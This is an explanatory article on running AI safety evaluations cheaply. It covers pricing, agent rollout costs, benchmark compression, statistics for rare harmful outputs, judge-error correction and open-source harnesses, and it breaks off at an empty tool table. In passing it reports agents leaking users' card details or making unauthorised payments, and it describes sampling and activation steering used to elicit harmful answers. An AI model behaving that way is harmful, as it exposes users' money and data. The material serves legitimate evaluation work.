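# Safety evaluation and monitoring of AI systems on a small budget

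## What does a safety evaluation consist of, and what does it cost?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can or does behave harmfully. Most such systems now run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to these models over the internet, and other firms build them into customer-service agents, coding tools and medical assistants. An evaluator gives the system prepared inputs, records what it does and grades the result. The harm might be help with a cyberattack, worse answers for one group than for another, a lie to the user, or an unauthorised payment.

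Safety evaluation includes several kinds of work. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, for instance whether it can find an exploitable flaw in a program. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. A bias audit checks whether a system treats groups of people differently. Interpretability researchers examine a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for evidence that its outputs don't give. Monitoring continues the evaluation after release, using inputs from real users instead of prepared ones.

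The best-funded evaluators are the companies that train the models and a few government institutes. Start-ups, firms that deploy another company's model, university groups, charities and regulators with a handful of technical staff also do much of the work, with far less money. Their needs differ from a large lab's. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, distinguish model developers, who want to learn which changes to training improve a model, from downstream developers, who want to know which system to put in a product. A housing charity with a chatbot for tenants is a downstream developer. It needs to know how one model behaves under one set of instructions. That question is much narrower than how dangerous the model is in general, and much cheaper to answer.

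### The parts of the bill

The cost of one evaluation is roughly:

items × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + computing hours + tool set-up + staff time

Items are the questions or tasks. Repeats matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* page equates one token with about three quarters of an English word. In October 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5.5, a strong general model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

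These costs can vary greatly depending on the model. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, a hundredfold difference. A company choosing a model for its product can pick a cheaper one, but a safety evaluator usually has to test the model the product already uses. Discounts help evaluators more. Anthropic, for example, halves its prices for requests that can wait to be processed in a batch.

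A team that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, pays for computing hours instead of tokens. *LongCapHarness* (2026) prices an hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at $3.85. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) puts the cost of 1,000 biomedical questions on Google's mid-sized Gemma 4 model at between $0.79 and $2.44, at a similar rate of $3.52 an hour.

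Grading costs almost nothing when a script can compare each answer with a key. Open-ended answers need a person or a judge model (a language model used to grade another model's outputs), and grading them can cost more than generating them. For *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models infer people's interests, generating one small model's answers took 54 H100-hours and judging them took 108.

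Tool set-up means installing and adapting an evaluation harness, the software that sends tests to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single benchmark for AI agents could take a person-week before they built a shared harness, which cut the time to hours.

### A static test of 500 questions

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each answered once and scored. Suppose a small team writes 500 questions to test whether its assistant gives dangerous medical advice. Each question, with its instructions, takes 300 tokens, and each answer takes 1,000, including any reasoning that the provider bills as output. On Claude Opus 5.5, the 150,000 input tokens cost $0.60 and the 500,000 output tokens cost $10. The team can grade the answers with a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs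 $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens per question, grading adds $2.50. The whole test costs $13.10, or about half that if the team submits the requests as a batch.

Real studies have cost even less. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a test of whether emotional wording sways rule-based decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight models for $5.35. Most of those models were small or cheap, and follow-up experiments with more expensive versions cost about $45. Large suites of static tests cost more. *MedHELM* (2025), which bundles 35 medical benchmarks, estimates an upper bound of $805 to $1,806 per model for several well-known models, including the fees for its judge models.

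For a static test of this size, labour costs far more than the model. Someone has to write the questions, check the judge's verdicts and read the worrying answers. Reading 500 answers at a minute each takes more than eight hours. At an assumed staff cost of $60 an hour, two days of work costs $960, about seventy times the model bill. A team that can pay its staff can therefore almost always afford the provider's fees.

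### Why agents cost more

A question-and-answer test can show what a system writes but not what it does with a web browser, a command line or a customer database. An agent evaluation tests this by having the model use tools over many steps to complete a task. A complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold.

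Agents are expensive because a language model keeps no memory of its own between calls. In the usual arrangement, the scaffold sends the model the whole history again at every step: the instructions, everything the model has written so far, and everything the tools have returned. If the opening instructions take *S* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* steps require

*nS* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

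input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Take an opening of 5,000 tokens and 40 steps that each add 1,500, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,000. One rollout then uses 1.37 million input tokens and only 20,000 output tokens. Doubling the steps to 80 multiplies the input by about 3.75. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found the same pattern in the records of eight leading models fixing real software bugs: input tokens account for most of the gap in cost between agents and ordinary chat about code.

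Providers reduce this cost with caching, which lets the model reuse text it has already processed. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back, compared with $4 per million to send it without caching. The table below shows the cost of a 50-task agent test with and without caching, alongside the cost of the static test. The agent test figures are based on Sonnet 5.5 reading each full transcript as judge and each rollout using one of Anthropic's hosted sessions for an hour, at $0.08.

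| Part of the bill | 500 questions | 50 agent tasks, no caching | 50 agent tasks, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $0.60 | $274.00 | $28.94 |
| Output tokens | $10.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Judge model | $2.50 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Hosted sessions | none | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total before labour | $13.10 | $305.00 | $59.94 |
| Staff time at $60 an hour | $960 (two days) | $2,400 (one week) | $2,400 (one week) |

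Most of the model bill is for output tokens in the static test and for input tokens in the agent test without caching. The agent test has a tenth as many tasks as the static test, but it costs over four times as much even with caching, and 23 times as much without it.

These assumptions are simplified, and real agents behave less predictably. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected measured costs for three frontier models on five software and assistant benchmarks, as of June 2026. Dividing each total by its number of tasks gives a range of $0.74 to about $12.50 per task, so 50 tasks would cost between $37 and $624. The cached estimate falls near the bottom of that range. A cautious team would run two or three tasks first and check what they cost.

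Labour is still most of the cost of the first run, but its share falls as the evaluation is reused. At $305 a run, eight runs cost as much as the week of set-up; with caching, it takes forty. A team can pass eight runs while testing a single prompt change. To compare the old version with the new, it needs several repeats of each, about five according to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which makes ten runs.

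### Published costs

The broadest public survey of what evaluators have paid is Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared formats for evaluation results. (Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and data.) The survey starts with HELM, a suite of static tests that Stanford University released in 2022. Running HELM on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing time. Much of that expense came from the suite's breadth, and later researchers found that a small fraction of the questions produced nearly the same ranking.

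Evaluating agents involves a different kind of expense. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, runs many models through the same agent benchmarks and records the cost. Its first 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. One of its benchmarks is GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web and reasoning over what it finds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a single GAIA run can cost up to $2,829 before any savings from caching.

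Longer tasks cost even more. *PaperBench* (2025) gives an agent 20 machine-learning papers and up to 12 hours on each to reproduce the results from scratch. Each attempt with OpenAI's o1 model costs about $400 in fees, or $8,000 for the set. Grading with the smaller o3-mini adds $66 per paper, for a total of $9,320. The Hugging Face survey gives about $9,500 for a full evaluation. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, about twice the cost of the attempts.

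| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in fees; 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for open models | Hugging Face |
| HAL (2025) | 21,730 rollouts, 9 models, 9 benchmarks | About $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| GAIA, as run by HAL | One agent, all tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| SWE-bench Verified (June 2026) | One agent, 500 software bugs | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
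| PaperBench (2025) | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Most of these benchmarks measure ability, and only incidentally harm. Their prices are still a fair guide to the price of a safety test, because testing whether an agent misuses a credit card requires running it through the same sort of long task. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's transcripts and found agents booking flights with the wrong card. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because web benchmarks of this kind give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. A safety evaluator who pays for rollouts and reads only the scores wastes much of the money.

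*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of a given level of performance fell. Newer models write more and newer tests run longer, which raises the cost.

### What extra spending buys

HAL's most quoted comparison comes from Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and completed 42%. This is good evidence that a much more expensive agent can perform no better. We can't infer much about the scaffolds from it, because the two agents also ran on different models, and the HAL results indicate that Claude models did better with Browser-Use while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

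The same difficulty affects a larger figure, the 33-fold variation in the cost of identical tasks that Hugging Face cites from a $22,000 set of experiments by a project called Exgentic. Hugging Face attributes the spread to the choice of scaffold, but it describes the experiments as a comparison of agent configurations, which can also differ in model. The spread may well come from both scaffold and model.

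A small coding benchmark, HumanEval, provides cleaner evidence. *AI Agents That Matter* used it to compare elaborate scaffolds with a very simple one that calls GPT-4 up to five times, with a little more randomness after each failure. The simple scaffold was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate ones. LATS, one of the elaborate scaffolds, cost over 50 times as much as the simple one. Nearly all the money in these runs went on calls to GPT-4, so here the cost difference does come from the scaffold.

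Paying for more reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons on HAL, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it. Even when a more expensive agent scores higher, the gap is often too small to trust. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 35 steps from a cheaper agent to a more expensive one that scored higher, across seven HAL benchmarks, and found 27 of them statistically unresolved. However, on six of HAL's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

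A cheap scaffold may hide the full extent of a model's abilities. This matters more to someone testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack than to someone buying a coding agent, who can take the cheapest one that works. On HAL, a general-purpose scaffold cost less than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it usually did worse. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs. According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, the team later gave Claude Opus 4.5 a newer scaffold built on Anthropic's coding tool. The results improved so much, partly because grading errors were corrected, that the team declared CORE-Bench solved. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, the earlier scaffold would have made the model look safer than it was.

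### Money, people and access

Lack of money is the easiest constraint to see. The HAL team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its Online Mind2Web tests because it expected them to cost about $20,000, even though the project had several funders and API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) donated by OpenAI. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed a later set of 29,923 HAL rollouts and reports that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

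Skilled people are also scarce. Each PaperBench marking scheme took an expert several full days to write, and the researchers found it hard to train others to write them well. Skilled people can also prevent wasted spending. HAL's team paid for a substantial set of customer-service rollouts before discovering that the scaffold's built-in examples included test questions, which made the results worthless. Cheaper tokens would have reduced the loss, but preventing it required someone who knew what to look for in the transcripts.

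An evaluation also requires access to the model. The PaperBench team could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of Anthropic's rate limits. Researchers who study activations need the model's parameters, which most leading commercial developers do not release. Even paid access may not reach the model an evaluator wants to test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, offers the company's most capable generally available model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, but explains that a less capable model will answer many queries about biology and cybersecurity. Security teams and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. An outside group without that approval can still usefully test how the product responds to dangerous requests, but it cannot learn what the underlying model would do without the safeguards, however much it spends on tokens.

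## How far can the test set and the grading be made cheaper?

Cutting a 500-question test to 100 questions saves little more than $10 in model fees and about $400 in reading time. Fees are a good reason to shrink a test when it is a public suite with tens of thousands of questions, or when a team reruns it after every prompt change.

Researchers have cut some test suites by a factor of 100 or more while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. But a safety evaluator usually wants to know how often one system does harm, including rare harm, and a method that ranks models very well can still estimate this poorly.

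### Shrinking a static test

If every model that gets one question right also gets another right, asking both wastes money. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) use this redundancy to choose a smaller set of questions. For each pair of questions, they measured how closely confidence in the two right answers correlated across 87 combinations of language model and prompt. The method groups the questions that correlate most closely and keeps the most central question of each group, called an anchor. A new model answers only the anchors, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. On one set of 872 questions, a model's answers to 30 anchors predicted its other 842 answers with 92% agreement. The method needs full results from at least ten earlier models, and Vivek and colleagues warn that it can fail on a new model that behaves differently from those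 models.

Item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT, gives a more compact description of each question. Its two-parameter formula for the probability that model *l* answers item *i* correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*α*ᵢ*θ*ₗ − *β*ᵢ)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, and the discrimination *α* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The term *β* sets the difficulty, and a model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals *β*/*α*. Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1. On an item with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, their chances of success are 27% and 73%, so a right answer is fair evidence that the model is the stronger one. On an item with *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1, the chances are 47.5% and 52.5%, so a right answer is almost no evidence of this. An item's information about ability is *α*²*P*(1 − *P*). As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*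 (2025) explains, discrimination helps most when the item's difficulty is close to the model's ability.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this formula to shrink MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the right and wrong answers of models that have already taken the full test.
2. Fit the formula to those answers. Each model gets several abilities instead of one, and each question gets a discrimination for every ability, plus a difficulty.
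3. Sort the questions into 100 clusters with similar parameters. Keep the question nearest the centre of each cluster, and weight it by the share of questions in that cluster.
4. Give the new model these 100 anchors and estimate its abilities from its answers.
5. Predict its chance of success on every question it has not seen, and blend that prediction with its weighted score on the anchors.

The procedure takes little computing power. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) repeated an adapted version of it for every benchmark and every split of models in its experiments.

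*SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network that predicts a model's full score from its answers to the anchors. It starts with a rough set of anchors and improves it over ten rounds, each time dropping the anchor that matters least to the prediction and adding the question whose pattern of right and wrong answers best matches the network's remaining errors. The method uses published results for about 5,000 models, and most of the gain seems to come from learning on all that data. On MMLU, the same kind of network had an average error of 0.85 points with 100 randomly picked anchors and 0.84 with 100 refined ones.

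*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) introduces Flash-HELM, a procedure for the HELM suite that uses larger samples for stronger models, on the view that nobody needs to know whether a poor model ranks 27th or 31st. It first ranks a new model on a sample of size 20. If the model falls in the bottom tier even after allowing for the uncertainty at that sample size, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and, for contenders for first place only, the full set, with a stricter standard of precision at each stage.

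| Method | Earlier results it needs | Size of the cut | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points (2023) | At least 10 models | To between 1 and 30 questions | Ranks models better than random samples of the same size |
| Flash-HELM (2023) | HELM scores of 37 models | Up to 200-fold less computing | Ranks of seven new models within the precision set for each tier |
| tinyBenchmarks (2024) | About 300 models | 14,000 questions to 100 | Average error of about 2 points on MMLU |
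| SparseEval (2026) | About 5,000 models | To 100 questions | Average error of 0.8 to 1.6 points on six benchmarks |

Zhang and colleagues describe their errors as below 1%, but in their own results this holds for only two of the six benchmarks. On a family of models held out of the training data, the average error was 2.1 points and the worst was 4.6. Anchor Points, the oldest method in their comparison, did worse. On ARC, a set of science questions, its error rose from 2.3 points with 80 anchor questions to 10.6 with 100.

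Random sampling is a strong alternative to these selection methods. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' scores on the full test must be for a small subset of questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method met that standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons among models of similar size were unreliable. Separating models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the selection methods.

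A small team loses little by drawing a random sample instead. It could not have used the clever methods on its own questions anyway, because they need the answers of dozens or thousands of earlier models, and nobody has those for a new test of a housing charity's chatbot. Perlitz and colleagues found that removing questions within each HELM topic barely changed the ranking, while removing whole topics changed it a good deal. A safety test should therefore keep all its categories of harm and use fewer questions in each.

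### Why small tests miss rare harms

Anchor questions are chosen because each represents many others, so the selection can miss questions that expose rare harms, which represent almost no others. Suppose 20 questions in a bank of 14,000 elicit dangerous advice. A random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of missing all 20. Clustering may do no better, since those 20 questions might not form their own cluster.

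Item response theory makes matters worse. At equal discrimination, an item's information is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when half of models pass and 0.0099 when 99% do. A question that 99% of models handle safely therefore provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that splits them evenly. Such a question is of little use for ranking models, but it may be the most important one in a safety test. An error of two percentage points either way is also too large for measuring a harm rate of 0.5%, though it is tolerable when models score 70%.

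Asking each question only once can also miss rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models, without any special wording to get round their safeguards. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The corresponding figures for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 64%. The Llama model looked safer than the Qwen model with few samples per request, but more dangerous after 1,000. Even the ranking of models, which the compression methods are designed to preserve, can therefore depend on how many times the tester asks each question.

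### What a clean result allows

Suppose a system gets through 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

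Tighter bounds quickly become expensive. Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which cost about $790 at the rate of the 500-question test. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million trials and about $79,000. For agents, 30,000 trials cost about $36,000 at $1.20 per rollout, the price of the cached test. The bound is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking 30 questions ten times each does not amount to 300 independent trials. The grader must also catch the failures. If it misses one in ten, the bound after 300 apparently clean trials rises from 1% to 1.1%.

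When failures do occur, the team should report a range for the failure rate. For 40 failures in 500 questions, the usual 95% margin, 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is 2.4 points either side of 8%. This formula is unreliable when failures are few. For one failure in 100, it gives 1% plus or minus 2 points, which includes negative failure rates. An exact binomial interval, which any statistics package will calculate, runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

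Reworded questions make a test look larger than it is. If a team writes 50 questions in ten versions each, and the results for any two versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 trials carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Perlitz and colleagues found that, for the same number of calls, pairing each question with one randomly chosen prompt gave steadier scores than running fewer questions with every prompt.

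A team that compares two versions of a system can make the comparison more precise at no cost by giving both the same questions. Suppose the old version fails 18 of 200 questions and the new one fails 10. If the two versions answered unrelated sets of questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If they answered the same questions, and only the old version failed nine of them while only the new version failed one, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

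### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A query can have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and never produce one in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for every query in a small set, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to estimate the highest in a much larger set.

In this trend, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

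Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, some with as few as 100 test queries, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query came that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Even this coarse a forecast may be enough to decide whether a system needs more work before release.

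An outside team would face two obstacles in using the forecast. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model. A team that can only collect answers would have to sample repeatedly, and 100 answers to each of 900 queries would cost about $2,400 at the rate of the 500-question test. The forecast also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a system switch to a different approach when one fails.

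Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how often an open-weight model responds harmfully. They adjust the model's activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough for rates near one in 10,000. It requires the model's parameters, so it won't work on a closed commercial model. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so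 even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

### Agent tests compress much less

Hugging Face estimates that agent benchmarks can be compressed 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for static ones. The estimate is based on *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, whose own figures are slightly lower. The paper's method keeps only tasks with a pass rate *P* between 30% and 70% among earlier agents, where *P*(1 − *P*) is high. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. The correlation between the resulting agent ranking and the full ranking averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, whereas with an unlucky random subset it could drop to 0.54.

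Agent benchmarks are harder to compress partly because they are already small. The eight in this study have between 45 and 307 tasks, and each task kept in a subset still needs a complete rollout. Agents' results on different tasks are also weakly correlated. The average correlation between two tasks ranges from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. With correlations this low, one task can't represent 100 others. Results also depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so a subset chosen with one set of scaffolds has to work for agents built on others.

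Testing agents only on tasks of medium difficulty saves a median of about $10 per agent on a customer-service benchmark and $189 on Online Mind2Web. Someone must first run five to fifteen agents on the full set to identify those tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes results for each task, so later users can avoid that expense.

The filter is a poor fit for safety work because it preserves rankings much better than scores, and safety evaluators need the scores. It would delete every task on which fewer than 30% of agents cause harm. It would also delete the hardest tasks from a test of dangerous capabilities, and evaluators are looking for a new model's first success on one of those tasks.

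Making a test less realistic can sometimes make it much cheaper. OpenAI offers a version of PaperBench that assesses the agent's code without running it. According to Hugging Face, this halves the cost of the attempts to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper. This version is a cheap proxy for the full benchmark, and it can't show whether the code would have reproduced the paper's results.

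### What repeated runs reveal

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents for industrial maintenance, distinguishes two ways of scoring repeated runs. Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of *k* runs, while pass^*k* requires success in all of them.

Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of customer-service tasks in a single run but 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If it had a 60% chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been only 1.7%. The agent must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others seldom, and a single run can't show which are which.

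The calculation is reversed for safety, because even a single harmful run matters. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment in 5% of runs on some task has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight runs.

Running each task eight times multiplies the cost by eight. Hugging Face estimates that this would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first round from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. For a small team, eight runs of the 50-task test in the previous section would cost only about $480 with caching and $2,440 without. If the team just wants the average rate of harm, it learns more from 400 rollouts on 400 different tasks than from eight rollouts on each of 50. But writing another 350 tasks would cost far more than the rollouts, so repeats are often the sensible choice.

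### Choosing a grader

Grading with an answer key is cheapest, and some open-ended tests can be rewritten to use one. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, turned tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and reading into multiple-choice questions and scored the probability that a model gave to each option. Evaluation was 35 times faster on average. The new versions ranked eight small open models in much the same order as the originals, with correlations between 0.67 and 1. A still cheaper version, which scored only the probability of the correct answer, failed badly on some tests and nearly reversed the ranking on factual questions.

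It is doubtful that this carries over to safety, because a model that picks the harmless option from a list may still write something harmful when it answers in its own words. Jones and colleagues raise the same concern about their own multiple-choice questions on power-seeking.

Searching for keywords is also nearly free. Jones and colleagues, who used keywords and exact sentences in many of their experiments, point out that an exact match misses the same instructions in a different word order. A keyword search tends to flag too much, because it can match an answer that names a chemical in order to warn against it. Scripts that grade agents have faults too. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of one airline customer-service test.

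Anything subtler has to be graded by a small classifier trained for the purpose, a general language model acting as judge, or a person. At the prices in the previous section, a general judge costs half a cent per answer, and a person who takes a minute costs a dollar. Angell and colleagues graded more than 3 million answers for each model, which would have cost over $15,000 per model with a general judge. They instead used a small classifier released with StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests in their test. It gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

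Even a tiny error rate matters at that volume. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe request has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. This could have inflated the 74% figure for the Llama model. A more reassuring result is that only 17.9% of requests ever drew a flagged answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms fell evenly across requests, the classifier wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's harmless answers.

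Most of the answers behind that impressive number were probably plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Fiction, partial instructions and refusals followed by hints are harder. A judge's error rate may differ from one kind of material to another, so a team has to measure it on its own system's answers. This is still necessary if the judge grades each answer several times. *AssetOpsBench* runs its judge five times on each record and averages the scores, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes.

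### Correcting the judge

Let TPR be the judge's hit rate, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and let FPR be its false-positive rate. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the judge flags a share of answers equal to TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Then *p* = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%, less than half the observed rate. In a test of 500 answers, the judge flags 40. About 16 of these are harmful and 24 are false alarms, and the judge misses about two harmful answers. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the judge is right about 95% of harmless answers, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones.

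The accuracy of the correction depends on the judge's estimated error rates, especially the false-positive rate. If the team estimated that rate from 200 harmless answers, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. The corrected rate of harm would be 6.8% with a false-positive rate of 2%, and zero with a false-positive rate of 8%. Raising the hit rate from 0.80 to 1 lowers the result only from 4% to 3.2%. The same judge can also have different error rates for two models if one of them tends to write long warnings that look like instructions. In that case, a difference in the observed rates may not show which model is safer.

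A team can avoid relying on borrowed error rates by having people label a random sample of the same answers. The simplest version of this method, known as prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels in the sample. This version works poorly for rare harms. With 10,000 answers, 400 human labels and the judge described above, the margin of error is more than 2 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 1.8 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge.

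Using the judge to choose which answers people read works much better. Suppose the judge flags 800 of the 10,000 answers. The team reads 200 of the flagged answers and 200 of the others, both chosen at random, and finds 80 harmful answers in the first group and one in the second. This implies that about 320 of the flagged answers are harmful, along with about 46 of the 9,200 that the judge passed. The total is about 366, or 3.7% of all answers, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Reading answers at random would take roughly 1,200 labels to get the same margin. The 400 labels cost $400 and the judge costs $50, whereas paying people to read everything would cost $10,000.

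Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one harmful answer the judge passed. The exact interval for one in 200 reaches 2.8%, which would mean about 250 undetected failures instead of 46. If the team has another day for reading, it should spend most of that day on answers the judge called safe.

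## Which open-source evaluation tools can a small team run?

In an afternoon, a programmer can write a script that sends 500 questions to a model and saves the answers, which may be enough for a single static test. The script becomes a burden once it also has to retry failed calls, stay under a provider's rate limit, give an agent a computer to work on and keep records that someone can regrade later. Several free harnesses already do all of this, so the team can spend its time on the tests.

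### What a harness does at each stage

Inspect is a general-purpose harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its partner Meridian Labs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. A run has five stages:

1. Load the tests. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the input and one for the target, which is either the right answer or guidance for the grader.
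2. Call the model. The solver may send each question once, or it may run an agent that reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. The tester can cap the messages, tokens, time or dollars that a task uses.
3. Run the agent's tools in isolation. Commands that the agent writes run inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, so that a mistake doesn't damage the tester's machine.
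4. Score the result by matching text, asking a judge model or running the tester's own code.
5. Write a log of the prompts, answers, tool calls and scores.

Isolation is the hardest stage to build by hand. The UK AI Security Institute found that existing products might let an agent run Python code safely but cut it off from the internet or files, which rules out many realistic tasks. Inspect has plug-ins for several kinds of isolated environment, including containers that run on a laptop.

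Inspect can apply a new scorer to the answers saved in its log, so a team that rewrites its marking guidance pays to rerun the judge but not the model under test.

A small team needs a spending cap in its provider account as well as the dollar limit, in case Inspect undercounts usage. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), until a fix in October 2026 Inspect undercounted usage when one call to a provider involved several billed requests.

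### Six free tools compared

Inspect, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Stanford's HELM mostly score a model's answers against correct answers or marking guidance. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT send a model hostile prompts and check its responses for failures. Promptfoo does both.

| Tool | What it tests | Skills and hardware | Grading | Agents | Maintainer or owner | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
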